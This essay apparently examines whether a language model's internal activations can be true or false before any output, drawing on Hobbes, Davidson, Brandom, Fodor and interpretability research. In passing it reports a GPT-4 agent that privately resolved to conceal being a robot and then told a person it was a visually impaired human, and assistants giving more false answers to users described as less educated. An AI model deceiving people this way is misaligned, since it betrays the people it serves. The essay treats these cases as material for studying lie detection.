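# Whether a machine learning system's internal states can be true or false without linguistic output

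## What does it mean to ask whether an internal state can be true or false?

Between taking in an input and producing an output, a machine learning system computes many numbers, which make up its internal states. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether these states can be true or false without being expressed in a sentence. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, held that truth and falsehood belong only to speech. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, often write as if he were wrong. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, conclude that large language models "linearly represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes attempts to catch models lying by locating their "beliefs" in their internal states and checking whether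 the output matches. This method works only if an internal state can be true when the output is false.

### A sentence about Paris

Take a language model, a neural network that has learned from text to predict what comes next. It has read the sentence "The city of Paris is in Australia." and has produced nothing yet. (The sentence follows a template from Marks and Tegmark's test statements, "The city of [city] is in [country].")

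The model handles the sentence as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with the full stop as its own token. The network passes the sequence through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token position. The list computed at one layer and one position is called an activation. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) writes the result of layer *i* for a text *x* as *h<sub>i</sub>(x)*, a table in which each row is the activation for one token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses "activation" for the value of a single neuron at a given layer and position.

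Position matters because information in models of this kind flows only forwards through the text. The activation over "Paris" cannot depend on a country named three words later, so the earliest place a state about the whole claim can exist is over "Australia". In LLaMA-2-13B, a model Meta released in 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that activations over the last word and the closing full stop influenced whether the model labelled a statement true or false. They took most of their readings at the full stop. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, information gathered at the full stop for sentences about cities but not for sentences translating Spanish words.

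After its last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Linguistic output begins when the software picks one of those tokens and adds it to the text. By this standard, a chain of thought, the working that some models write out before answering, is output even if the user never sees it. Marks and Tegmark describe a 2023 case in which an agent running on GPT-4 wrote in a private scratchpad that it should not reveal it was a robot, then told a person that it was a human with impaired vision. Because the scratchpad is also language, comparing it with the lie compares two pieces of text and does not examine the activations behind them.

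Internal states are not always clearly separate from output. When a prompt ended with "This statement is:", Marks and Tegmark could apply the model's final decoding step directly to some late activations and get tokens such as "TRUE". Those activations come before any output, but they may represent only which word to produce.

### Truth conditions and what has them

A truth condition is how the world must be for a sentence or a state to be true. The sentence "Paris is in Australia" is true if Paris is in Australia, and its truth value is false because the world does not meet that condition. A false sentence has just as definite a truth condition as a true one, so the first question about an activation is whether it has a truth condition at all. A sentence's truth condition also depends on what its words refer to. There is a Paris in Texas, so the truth condition of a sentence about Paris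 depends on which Paris it means. Marks and Tegmark avoided this problem by keeping only cities of more than half a million people whose names no other city on their list shared.

Plenty of meaningful text has no truth value. Marks and Tegmark do not assign a truth value to "What country is Paris in? France", which they treat as question answering, and *The Trilemma of Truth* uses the labels "true", "false" and "neither".

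Some representations are correct or incorrect by degrees. A map with Paris a kilometre out of place is less accurate than a good survey map but far more accurate than one with Paris near Perth. A map has an accuracy condition, which is how the world must be for the map to be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* follows the common practice of calling beliefs true, such as the belief that Elvis is dead, and experiences accurate, such as a visual experience of a ripe strawberry as red. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, counts the map-like states of a mouse as true or false too, since their content can be given as a set of possible worlds, meaning all the ways things could be that would make the state correct. Whether map-like states can be true or only accurate affects how much one has to show about an activation.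 A list of continuously varying numbers seems more like a map than a sentence, though the resemblance may mislead. For anyone who distinguishes accuracy from truth, evidence that an activation is accurate is not yet evidence that it is true.

In either case, it is what the numbers represent that is correct or incorrect, not the numbers themselves, just as a printed sentence is true because of what it says and not because of its ink. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, the physical or numerical state that does the representing, from the content, what it represents to be so. In the example, the vehicle would be the activation over the full stop, and its content might be that Paris is in Australia. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* points out that researchers blur this distinction when they use "feature" both for a direction in a network's activations and for the thing in the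 world that the direction supposedly stands for. "Representation" is also used loosely in machine learning, where it often means any intermediate pattern of activity. That makes every activation a representation by definition, including ones that could not be wrong about anything.

To be true or false, an internal state must also represent a proposition, such as that Paris is in Australia, and not only the concepts in it. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in a network's activations that predicts and causally affects the presence or expression of a concept. But a concept on its own is not true or false. Features for *Paris* and *Australia* could be active after "Paris is in Australia", "Paris is not in Australia" and "Is Paris in Australia?" alike. Similarly, Chalmers notes that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active whether a system represents "Kill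 humans" or "Don't kill humans". Finding features for a proposition's concepts active at the end of a sentence therefore does not show that the network has combined them into that proposition.

### Content without commitment

A person who supposes that Paris is in Australia can infer that July is a winter month there. The supposition is false even though the person doesn't believe it.

Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, argued that a thought can have the same content whether or not anyone assents to it, a point he credited to the logician Gottlob Frege. Consider the argument "If Paris is in Australia, July there is cold; Paris is in Australia; so July there is cold." It is valid only if "Paris is in Australia" means the same in both premises, yet nobody asserts it in the first. Similarly, a speaker who asserts "Either Paris is in Australia or it is in France" asserts neither half. The truth of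 the whole still depends on the truth values of the halves, so the halves must have truth values without being asserted. Marks and Tegmark relied on this when they joined pairs of city statements with "or". They made each half true with probability 1 − 1/√2, about 0.29, so that both halves, and therefore the joined statement, are false half of the time.

Gilbert Ryle, Geach's main target, thought that the clauses of an "if" sentence only specify possible statements, and are no more statements than a licence to export bicycles is a bicycle. Geach replied that if we can already tell what truth value such a clause would have when asserted, refusing to call it true or false is an empty decision about words. He associated a more interesting rival view with Spinoza, that a thought is an assertion by default and loses that character only inside a larger thought. On this view, a boy who has nothing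 in mind but a winged horse cannot help believing in it. An abstract from the Collège de France (2021) presents this as a serious alternative, alongside Aristotle's view that to predicate a property of something is already to judge that the thing has it. If Spinoza was right, a state representing Paris as being in Australia would amount to acceptance when nothing else in the network embeds or counters it. Geach noted that his main point would hold even then, since the same thought could still be asserted at one time and unasserted at another without a change of content.

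We can therefore ask two separate questions about the activation over the full stop. The first is what it represents as being the case. The second is what the system does with that content, whether it accepts it, supposes it, aims at it or merely registers that somebody wrote it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in the representational theory of mind, believing that Elvis is dead and fearing that he is dead are different relations to the same representation. So someone who denies that any machine has beliefs can still grant that an activation has a truth condition. And even if the activation does have the content that Paris is in Australia, it does not follow that the model believes it.

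A speaker or model can produce a sentence without being committed to its truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on assertion gives the example of someone who recites "The curfew tolls the knell of parting day" for the sound of it. Similarly, a model that writes "Paris is in Egypt" because the prompt asked for a wrong answer has produced a false sentence while following its instructions. Marks and Tegmark set such cases aside.

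### Three states that are easy to confuse

"The model represents a falsehood" can mean that the model represents something false, or that it represents something as false. These two states have different truth conditions, and some internal signals that appear whenever a statement is false may be neither kind of state.

| State over the full stop | Correct when | After "The city of Paris is in Australia." | If the same state occurs after "The city of Paris is in France." |
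|---|---|---|---|
| Represents Paris as being in Australia | Paris is in Australia | False | False |
| Represents the statement just read as false | That statement is false | True | False |
| Merely correlates with false statements | No such condition | Neither | Neither; the correlation has an exception |

A network processing the sentence "Paris is in Australia" could contain two states with opposite truth values. One represents Paris as being in Australia. This state is about a city, and it is false, though the network may well need something like it to follow the text, for example to work out which ocean would be nearest if the sentence were right. The other state represents the sentence as false. It is about the sentence and is correct exactly when the sentence is false, so here it is true. If the same state occurred after a sentence placing Paris in France, it would be false.

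Representing the statement "Paris is in Australia" as false is also not quite the same as representing that Paris is not in Australia. Someone who learns from a trustworthy friend that the sentence in a sealed envelope is false can represent it as false without knowing what it is about. A person can also represent a statement as false without committing to its being false, as in "if that statement is false, the answer to the quiz is B". Geach made the corresponding point about negation, that someone can put forward the negation of a claim without rejecting the claim.

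A state that merely correlates with falsehood can look from outside just like a verdict that a statement is false. A state that responds to unlikely wording is one example. For plain city statements, LLaMA-2-70B tended to assign higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones (a correlation of 0.85 between truth and log probability). For versions with "not", the correlation reversed to −0.63, because the model still ranked France as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". A state that responded to improbable text would therefore accompany most false plain city statements, including the one about Australia, but would tend to accompany true statements when "not" was added. That change would not be a mistake about Paris. If the state represents anything, it represents how unusual the wording is, and it may represent that correctly in both cases.

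*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) says that a theory of representation has to explain how a state comes to have determinate content when it is statistically related to many things at once. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that a representation must be capable of misrepresentation, meaning that it can represent something as so when it is not. Its example is a network that mislabels a set of shapes, apparently because some part of it represents two different shapes as the same. The content of that internal state helps to explain the mistaken output, so the error is more than a failed correlation.

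It is hard to tell in advance which description fits the signals in real language models. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests that true and false statements separate in a network's activations because, in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and falsehoods near falsehoods. A network that encoded which kind of text it was processing would predict the next words better. This encoding might amount to representing statements as false, or it might be a way of sorting texts by which statements tend to appear together. A probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as truth from activations, could succeed in either case.

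### Three senses of "without linguistic output"

In the Paris example, the model has not yet produced any words, but it has learned from a vast amount of human text, has just read a sentence, and is about to write more. Someone who thinks that truth depends on language could therefore accept that the model's states are true or false at this point, on the grounds that they get their content from the words around them.

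A language model's output may also conflict with its internal state. Suppose a model answers "Australia" when asked where Paris is, although its activation over the full stop in "Paris is in Australia." represented that statement as false. Such cases do seem to occur. Marks and Tegmark cite a 2022 result by Perez and colleagues in which AI assistants gave more false answers when the prompt described the user as less educated. In such a case, if the internal state has the content it seems to have, it is true while the output is false, so it cannot get its truth value from the output. If the state merely correlates with falsehood, it has no content that could contradict the answer. Even a real mismatch would not be a lie if the model was playing a role or following an instruction to answer wrongly.

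Some systems never produce language at all. Chalmers discusses a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. A probe could detect from the network's activations whether there was a black tile on a given square. The network outputs moves, which are neither true nor false. Chalmers is even willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature as being 60 degrees. These systems neither produce sentences nor learn from human prose, so their states cannot get truth conditions from either source.

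The answer may differ between these cases. Anyone who holds that states become true or false through their connection with words may accept that the silent language model's states can be true or false but deny this of the Othello network's. In another respect the case for the Othello network is stronger, because its states are plausibly about a board, whereas Chalmers finds it tricky to say whether a language model's states are mainly about words or also about the world. A model could have a state that correctly predicts what people write about Paris without having any state that represents the city's location.

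## Why did Hobbes say that truth and falsehood belong only to speech?

In chapter 4 of *Leviathan* (1651), available in modern spelling as Standard Ebooks' *Of Speech*, Hobbes writes that "true" and "false" are "attributes of speech, not of things", and that someone without speech can be in error but cannot be charged with untruth. He bases both claims on his account of names.

Hobbes calls any word or phrase that applies to one thing or to many a name. "Peter", "tree" and "just" are all names. He also counts "he that in his actions observeth the laws of his country" as a single name, equivalent to "just".

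1. Only names are universal. "Man" applies to Peter, to John and to every other man, but no general man exists alongside them.
2. An affirmation joins two names, as "a man is a living creature" does.
3. An affirmation is true if the second name signifies everything that the first name signifies. Otherwise it is false.
4. Truth therefore consists in the right ordering of names.
5. Without speech there are no names to order, so there is neither truth nor falsehood.

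On Hobbes's account, as Duncan (2012) puts it in *Hobbes on language*, "A is B" is true if and only if everything named by "A" is also named by "B". "A man is a living creature" is true because "living creature" names Peter, John and every other man, as well as every horse and lion. "Man is a stone" is false because "stone" names no man. In *De Corpore* (1655), Hobbes adds that "some man is sick" is true because "sick" is the name of some man, so for sentences with "some", the two sets of named things only have to overlap.

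The word "signifies" in the third premise is ambiguous. Duncan argues in *Hobbes, Signification, and Insignificant Names* that Hobbes says names signify ideas when he states his theory, but elsewhere writes as if they signify the things they name. The premise works only if names signify things. If "man" signified a speaker's idea of a man, then under the rule a sentence's truth would depend on how ideas compare with one another, whatever men were like. So although Hobbes holds that only speech can be true or false, whether a sentence is true still depends on the things its names apply to.

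The argument has a gap between the third premise and the fifth. A rule for when affirmations are true does not show that only affirmations can be true, and Hobbes gives no separate reason for that claim in the passage.

The premise about universals does not close this gap either. At most it shows that a creature without names cannot have general thoughts, and a thought about one particular city need not be general. Even that limited conclusion is disputable. Duncan's *Hobbes, Universal Names, and Nominalism* (2012) notes that many of Hobbes's contemporaries rejected universal things but accepted universal ideas, whereas Hobbes rejected both. Duncan suggests that Hobbes may have rejected universal ideas because he held that we think in images, and any picture of a man is a picture of some particular man. But a picture of a black cat may resemble several black cats, so an image could perhaps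 be general in the way Hobbes thought only names could be.

### What a mind can do without words

Hobbes thinks that people can think without words. He calls a train of thoughts "mental discourse" and says that the general use of speech is to turn it into words. In *De Corpore* he describes a man who sees something far off and has only the idea of a body. As the man comes closer, he sees it move and adds the idea of something living. When he is closer still, he hears a voice and adds the idea of something rational. As the other person walks away, he loses these ideas in the opposite order. Hobbes calls this reasoning because he thinks all reasoning is adding and subtracting. He says it would happen even if nobody had yet given anything a name.

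In *Leviathan*, Hobbes imagines a man born deaf, with no use of speech, who looks at a triangle with two right angles beside it. By comparing them, the man can find that the triangle's three angles equal the two right angles. If he is shown a triangle of another shape, he has to compare the angles again. A man who has words can notice that the result depended only on the figure having straight sides and three angles. Those are the features for which he called it a triangle, so he can conclude that the result holds for every triangle. With speech, he can form a general rule and remember it. But the deaf man has still learned something about the first triangle, and if he had compared the angles carelessly, he would have got it wrong.

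In chapter 5 of *Leviathan*, *Of Reason, and Science*, Hobbes says that people can reckon without words about particular things, as when they see one thing and guess what will follow. If the expected thing does not follow, he calls this error, and he says even the most prudent people are liable to it. He calls it absurdity when we reason in general words and reach a false general conclusion. He separates the two because an error concerns something that could have happened, whereas nobody can conceive of a false general assertion being true. His examples of absurdity include a "round quadrangle" and an immaterial substance.

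This contrast between error and absurdity does not hold up well. In *De Corpore* Hobbes says that "every crow is black" may be true now and false later. It would then be a false general assertion, but anyone could still conceive of its being true. Duncan finds that Hobbes sometimes uses "absurd" for contradictions and sometimes as a dramatic word for "false". The part of the contrast that matters for truth is that error can happen without words, while falsehood and absurdity cannot.

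A language model's wrong prediction is an error in Hobbes's sense, but not a falsehood. If LLaMA-2-70B ranks "France" highest after "The city of Paris is not in", as it did for Marks and Tegmark, and the text continues with "Egypt", the model has predicted something that did not follow. The prediction is not false, because it does not by itself join the name "Paris" to another name. If the software instead adds "France" to the text, the result is a false sentence.

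*De Corpore* has an even closer pair of cases. Someone sees the sun reflected in water and then sees it in the sky. If he calls both of them "sun" and says that there are two suns, he has said something false, which only humans can do. If he merely imagines that the sun itself is in the water, he has made what Hobbes calls a tacit error, which any creature with senses can make. This is an error because the sun is not in the water. So although Hobbes refuses to call it a falsehood, he accepts that a wordless state can have a condition for being correct and can fail to meet it, which is very close to saying that it has a truth condition.

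Hobbes seems to limit truth and falsehood to speech because he thinks falsehood breaks an agreement. He writes that names get their meaning from "the will and consent of men", and that people speak falsely when they carelessly depart from the names they have agreed on. An animal that expects food and gets none has broken no agreement. This explains why Hobbes speaks of a man's being "charged" with untruth, as if it were an offence. But this account does not fit most false statements. A person who says that Paris is in Australia because of a bad geography lesson may use both names exactly as everyone else does. The mistake is in the person's belief, which could have been just as mistaken if the person had never spoken.

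### Did Hobbes mean to exclude thoughts?

Hobbes's phrase "attributes of speech, not of things" does not mention thoughts. In *De Corpore* he uses the same contrast against some writers on metaphysics, who held that being a thing, being one thing and being a true thing are the same. On their view, truth is a property of whatever exists, as when people speak of true gold. Hobbes calls this "trifling and childish". He explains that when we say a man's image in a mirror is not a true man, we mean only that the sentence "the image is a man" is false. The image is still a true image. Read this way, the phrase corrects a mistake about objects and leaves open whether thoughts can be true.

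Elsewhere in the same book, Hobbes denies that thoughts can be true or false. In the next paragraph he says that truth and falsity have a place only among creatures that use speech. Animals that see a man's image in a mirror may fear it or fawn on it as if the man were there, but they take it only as being like him, not as true or false, and "in this they are not deceived". Two chapters later he says that neither things nor "imaginations of things" can be false, since they are truly what they are. Hobbes aimed the phrase "not of things" at the scholastic doctrine, but he does hold the wider view that people usually quote him for, that only speech can be true or false.

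Hobbes's argument about imaginations confuses a representation with its content. If a mental image of the sun in the water can't be false because it is truly a mental image, then a printed sentence can't be false either, because it is truly a printed sentence. Yet Hobbes thinks that sentences can be false. He could answer that images, like clouds, assert nothing, and that we are the ones who say it will rain when we see clouds. But then the mistake can lie in our taking the clouds as a sign of rain, and his own examples show that people and animals take things as signs without speaking. His claim that the animal at the mirror is not deceived is also hard to reconcile with his later claim that all creatures with senses are liable to errors of this sort.

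An activation in a neural network is truly the list of numbers that it is, whatever the input. That leaves open whether it represents anything, and whether what it represents can be false.

### Do private words count as speech?

Even if truth requires speech, it may not require anyone to speak aloud. Hobbes distinguishes marks, which we choose to help us recall our thoughts, from signs, which make those thoughts known to others. In *De Corpore* he says that names serve as marks before they serve as signs, and that they would be useful to a man alone in the world.

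Whether this man's names could form something true depends on what Hobbes means by speech, and he is not consistent. In *De Corpore* he defines speech as words connected so that they become signs of our thoughts, and says that we make signs for the use of others. On a strict reading, the solitary man has names but no speech, so nothing in his private notes is true or false. In *Leviathan*, however, speech includes the names people use to register their own thoughts and recall them later. One abuse of speech he lists there is deceiving oneself by registering thoughts in words of shifting meaning. In chapter 5 he adds that we "mark" our thoughts with general names when we reckon by ourselves, and "signify" them when we prove our results to other people.

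The *Leviathan* reading fits the rest of *De Corpore* better. There Hobbes describes someone silently reasoning that men are bodies because they are living creatures and all living creatures are bodies. The thinker pictures a man speaking and remembers the name "man", pictures the same man moving and remembers "living creature", and pictures him filling a space and remembers "body". He concludes that all three are names of one thing, and so that "man is a living creature" is a true proposition. Hobbes infers that creatures without speech have no thought corresponding to such an argument, because the thinker has to remember the names as well as the thing. He also defines a name as a word that *may* be a sign to others when someone pronounces it, which suggests that the possibility of communication is enough.

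On this reading, truth needs names but not an utterance. A chain of thought that no user sees would then count as speech, because it consists of words in order. An activation is much harder to count as speech. Hobbes defines marks as sensible things that someone takes "at pleasure" to recall an earlier thought. Training determined the numbers that a network computes at a full stop, so neither a person nor the network chose them for that purpose.

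Hobbes might instead have compared the activation to a listener's understanding, which he defines as "conception caused by speech." A listener understands when the words produce the thoughts they are meant to signify. A model's state after reading "The city of Paris is in Australia." is also caused by speech. If that state is anything like understanding, it resembles the listener's conception rather than the words. But Hobbes would call the sentence false, not the conception, so the comparison doesn't change his restriction of truth and falsehood to speech.

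### Descartes on the Frenchman and the German

Hobbes had tried out part of this view ten years before *Leviathan*, in a set of objections that René Descartes received in 1641. *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies*, modernised by Jonathan Bennett in 2006, includes them with Descartes's answers. Hobbes wrote that if reasoning is nothing but joining names with the verb "is", then we learn from our conclusions only whether we have combined the names of things according to our own conventions, and nothing about the nature of things.

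Descartes replied that in reasoning we join the things that names signify, not the names. A Frenchman and a German can reason about the same things even though they think in completely different words. He added that Hobbes had refuted himself by mentioning conventions about what words signify, because if words signify something, our reasoning can be about what they signify.

This is a strong reply to what Hobbes wrote in 1641, but a weaker one to the rule in *Leviathan*, which already refers to the things named. Hobbes can say that the French and German sentences are true together because their words for "man" apply to the same individuals, and so do their words for "living creature". He can also point out that both men have a language. So although the example shows that truth does not depend on French or on German, it does not show that someone with no language could think something true.

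Hobbes would still have trouble explaining how the two men think the *same* thing. He says that "man" and "rational" are names of equal extent, so each applies to everything the other does. By his rule, "Peter is a man" and "Peter is rational" are then true in exactly the same cases. Yet a Frenchman who thinks the first and a German who thinks the second do not have the same thought. To tell the thoughts apart, Hobbes has to appeal to the different conceptions that go with the names. Those conceptions are then part of what is said, which is close to Descartes's point.

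Hobbes and Descartes also disagreed about silent affirmation. Hobbes claimed in the same exchange that affirming and denying do not exist without language, so animals cannot affirm anything "even in thought". He held that when we say a man is running, our thought is just like that of a dog that sees its master run. Descartes answered that seeing a man run obviously differs from silently affirming to oneself that one sees him. He is right, but Hobbes can reply that the affirmation differs because it uses silent words. Descartes gives no example of affirming without words.

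Even if Hobbes were right about affirmation, his conclusion about truth would not follow. Geach's distinction between having a thought and assenting to it also applies to the dog. If the dog's thought is just like ours, it has the same content about the man, and that content could be correct or incorrect whether or not the dog can affirm it.

### Leibniz on arbitrary signs

In *De Corpore* Hobbes says that people made the first truths arbitrarily when they named things. It is true that man is a living creature, he says, because people chose to give both names to the same thing. Duncan reports in *Hobbes, Universal Names, and Nominalism* that Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz called Hobbes an ultranominalist and, like other contemporaries, objected that on Hobbes's view people could not say the same thing in different languages.

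In a dialogue of 1677, Leibniz granted that the characters we reason with are arbitrary but denied that the relations among them are. Couturat (2012) explains in *The Logic of Leibniz* that "characters" covers all written, drawn or sculpted signs, not just words. For example, 7 + 5 = 12 in decimal notation becomes 111 + 101 = 1100 in binary, which uses only the digits 0 and 1. People can choose either notation, but they can't then choose the answer, and the sums in the two notations correspond step by step.

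Hobbes can accept much of this. He says in *Leviathan* that we give one universal name to many things because they are alike in some quality, and Duncan takes this as a limit on how arbitrary naming can be. Suppose people had used "living creature" only for stones. Men would still have been alive, but the sentence "man is a living creature" would have been false, and people would have needed other words to state the fact. Hobbes's claim about arbitrary truths is most plausible for definitions, where the choice of names settles whether the sentence is true. It fails for "every crow is black" unless people make blackness part of what "crow" means, because otherwise their use of the word doesn't settle what colour the next crow will be.

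Leibniz's objection counts against the idea that truth is arbitrary, but it does not show that truth can exist without signs, because the relations he describes are relations among characters. It also weakens the special position that Hobbes gives to words. If a diagram or a string of digits can carry the same relations as a sentence, reasoning can be right or wrong even when its signs do not belong to a spoken language. Leibniz's reckoner and Descartes's Frenchman both have signs to reason with, but the deaf man with his triangle has none. Twentieth-century philosophers argued at length over whether someone like him could believe anything.

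## Do later arguments show that truth requires a language?

Hobbes accepted that his deaf man had thoughts but would not call them true or false. The American philosopher Donald Davidson went further, arguing in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that a creature without a language has no beliefs at all, and therefore no true or false ones.

### Davidson's argument from error

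Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, sets out the three premises of the second essay:

1. Any attitude towards a proposition, such as hoping or fearing that Paris is in Australia, requires a background of beliefs.
2. Having a belief requires having the concept of belief.
3. Having the concept of belief requires having a language.

It follows that a creature without a language cannot hope, fear or believe anything.

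Davidson explains the concept of belief with the example of someone who believes he has a coin in his pocket, reaches in, and is surprised to find nothing there. Besides no longer expecting a coin, he comes to believe that his earlier belief was wrong, so he must have the idea of a world that is a certain way whatever he thinks about it. Davidson calls this idea the concept of objective truth.

Communication gives people a use for this concept. A listener has to work out what a speaker believes and what her words mean at the same time. If the speaker says "There is a coin in my pocket" and the pocket is empty, either her words mean something unusual or she is wrong, and the second explanation often makes better sense of her. Anyone who interprets other people therefore has to distinguish how things are from how someone believes them to be.

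This shows that language is enough for the concept of objective truth, but the argument works only if language is also necessary. In "Rational Animals", Davidson supported that claim with an analogy rather than a proof. A person who cannot move cannot measure how far away an object is, but someone who can walk can sight the object from both ends of a line of known length and calculate the distance. In the analogy, two speakers stand at the ends of the line, and the line is their language. By 1991 Davidson was stating the claim outright: "Only communication can provide the concept".

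The argument depends most on this claim, and Ludwig gives two reasons to reject it. First, one thinker can have two points of view at different times. Suppose a woman sees what she takes to be a man on a hillside, walks closer, and then sees a small withered tree. Men don't turn into trees, so she has to give up one of her beliefs. If she has the concept of a false belief, she can use it here with nobody else present. Hobbes's man approaching a distant body is in much the same position. Second, one creature may be able to tell that another is mistaken without talking to it, as people do when they see a dog barking up the wrong tree. Davidson can't reply that a dog without language has no beliefs, since that is what he set out to prove.

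The second premise is also doubtful. In "The Problem of Objectivity", Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, points out that it would be easy to build a machine that seeks out sunny places and puts on sunglasses, yet has no thoughts. To believe that the sun is shining, a creature must understand what it is for the sun to shine, which takes many other beliefs, and it must be able to hold the belief when it is false. These demands are reasonable, but they don't amount to the second premise, because a creature could understand what sunshine is, and be wrong about whether there is any, without ever having thought about beliefs.

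Even if all three premises were true, they would apply only to attitudes such as belief, so they would not rule out truth conditions for states that are not beliefs. To rule those out, Davidson would need an argument about what gives states their content, and he developed one in the 1990s.

### What infants and other primates can do

Whether the evidence from infants counts against Davidson depends partly on what he means by "the concept of belief". *Davidson's Master Argument* considers several senses. In a demanding one, a child has the concept once she can tell that someone else has a false belief, which children manage in the standard tests at about four. But two- and three-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", so they seem to have beliefs without the concept, which would make the second premise false. Some psychologists think the standard tests are too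 hard and that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If so, the third premise is false instead.

Davidson probably had something less demanding in mind, because he treated surprise as the mark of having the concept, and researchers can look for surprise in creatures that don't speak. In an experiment Karen Wynn published in 1992, five-month-old infants saw one toy and then a second go behind a screen. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Other primates also look longer at events they had reason not to expect. In a 2000 study, Hare and colleagues found that low-ranking primates approached food near a dominant male only when he could not see it. This suggests that they keep track of what others can see, though not that they understand false beliefs.

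The looking times are weaker evidence than *Davidson's Master Argument* takes them to be. A long look suggests that the infant expected something else, but it doesn't show that the infant thinks it was wrong, as the man with the empty pocket does. *Davidson's Master Argument* holds that an infant grasps the difference between belief and reality if it trusts what it sees over what it had pictured. By that standard, a short program that predicts a sensor's next reading, and overwrites its prediction when the reading differs, would have a concept of objective truth.

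It seems safer to say that the infant's expectation was wrong and leave open whether the infant has a concept of error. That still counts against Davidson, because an expectation that can be wrong would be right under some condition. The same reasoning might apply to the program's prediction, but anyone who doubts that such a simple program represents anything will want a further test.

### Sellars and Brandom on facts and reasons

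The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars tied awareness to language in a different way, by considering how a child learns a first word. Locke and Hume had assumed that just by having sensations, people can notice what sort of thing they are seeing, such as a certain shade of red. A child could then learn "red" by attaching the word to something she had already noticed. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars objected that this assumes what needs explaining, because a child who notices that a ball is red is already aware of a fact.

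Sellars concluded that all awareness of sorts, resemblances and facts is "a linguistic affair". In his view, a child who has not yet learned a language may have sensations of red, but she is not aware that anything is red. He thought we easily miss this because we imagine the child as we would be in a strange forest on a dark night, with a dim awareness of her surroundings that only needs sharpening.

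Sellars did not identify thinking with talking, so he too left room for unspoken thoughts in someone who has learned a language. He held that saying the German word "rot" means red amounts to saying that it plays the same role in German as "red" plays in English. That role may be very complicated, and he denied that "red" means red just because people use it as an adjective and say it when they see red things. An image classifier that labels red things "red" plays one part of the role. A language model that learns only from text plays another part, since it connects "red" with thousands of other words but has never responded to a red thing.

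Robert Brandom developed this idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On his view, a claim gets its content from its place in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who claims that Paris is in Australia is also committed to the claim that it is in the southern hemisphere, and others can ask what entitles her to say so. Speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

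Fenoglio (2026) applies this to language models in *Asymmetric Communication*. People interpret a model's outputs, challenge them and use them as reasons, but on his account the model makes no commitments. He argues that no behaviour, including withdrawing a claim after a user objects, could show that a chatbot is taking part. Taking part depends on having a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and he leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system one. If he is right, neither making a model more capable nor examining its activations more closely would settle whether it makes commitments.

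Brandom's account explains why we don't hold a language model responsible for what it produces, but it is less convincing about truth conditions. A page by an unknown writer can contain a false statement even if there is nobody left to challenge. Brandom could say that its words have meaning because people elsewhere use them to give reasons, but then a model's outputs can get their meaning in the same way.

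Another problem is that a scorekeeper's own state already has content. To keep score, she has to take someone else to be committed to Paris being in Australia, and she may be mistaken about whether he is. If the content of her state depends on someone else's scorekeeping, it is hard to see how the practice ever started. Otherwise, some content does not depend on the practice.

Brandom also distinguishes his own view, strong inferentialism, from a stronger version he calls hyper-inferentialism. In hyper-inferentialism, the inferences between sentences are enough to fix their content. Strong inferentialism also counts moves from perception into language, as when someone sees rain and says so, and from language into action. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) suggests that models that learn only from text may fit hyper-inferentialism, while models that also take images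 could fit strong inferentialism.

### Fodor's inner language

Jerry Fodor defended almost exactly the picture of the child that Sellars had warned against. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) he argued that people can learn a first language only because they already have an inner one. To learn the predicate "is a city", a child must form a hypothesis such as "'x is a city' is true if and only if x is G", where G is a predicate she already understands. If G belongs to another public language, she must have learned that language too, which raises the same question of how she learned it. So the first G must belong to a system of inner symbols she never had to learn. These symbols combine as words do, so that symbols for Paris and Australia can form a larger symbol that is true only if Paris is in Australia.

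If Fodor is right, a child's inner symbols have truth conditions before the child can speak, and Sellars is wrong to deny that awareness of facts comes before language. Fodor also thought it obvious that infants and animals think, which is a reason to reject Davidson's conclusion whatever his premises. But Fodor's argument about learning works only if learning a word means testing a hypothesis about it. Someone who thinks, as Sellars did, that a child learns "red" by practice and correction can reject that assumption.

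Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, propose that a language model's activations refer to things in the world and have truth conditions. Two of the requirements they consider come from Fodor, and they argue that language models satisfy both. The first is that inner states must help cause what the system does. The second is that reasoning with those states must follow familiar patterns. For example, a system that represents Paris as being in Australia should be ready to treat July as a winter month there.

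If they are right, language models are a problem for Fodor's argument about learning. Goldstein and Levinstein describe training as adjusting the model's parameters to improve its predictions. Nobody supplies the model with an inner language in which to frame hypotheses about what words mean. The model would then have acquired states with truth conditions while learning a language. A network that has never processed language would be a better test of Fodor's claim that inner symbols can have truth conditions before any public language. His argument also does not explain what makes an inner symbol stand for Paris rather than Perth, which naturalistic theories of content try to do.

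### Burge on perception

Tyler Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that representation begins with perception. According to Schwarz's *Review of Tyler Burge*, the book holds that an animal attributes properties to what it perceives. To do this, the animal needs only a suitable causal relation to its surroundings, not a language or knowledge of what makes something a thing of a given kind. *Critical notice of Tyler Burge Origins of Objectivity* adds that, for Burge, so many animals can perceive because they don't have to represent the conditions that make their perception possible.

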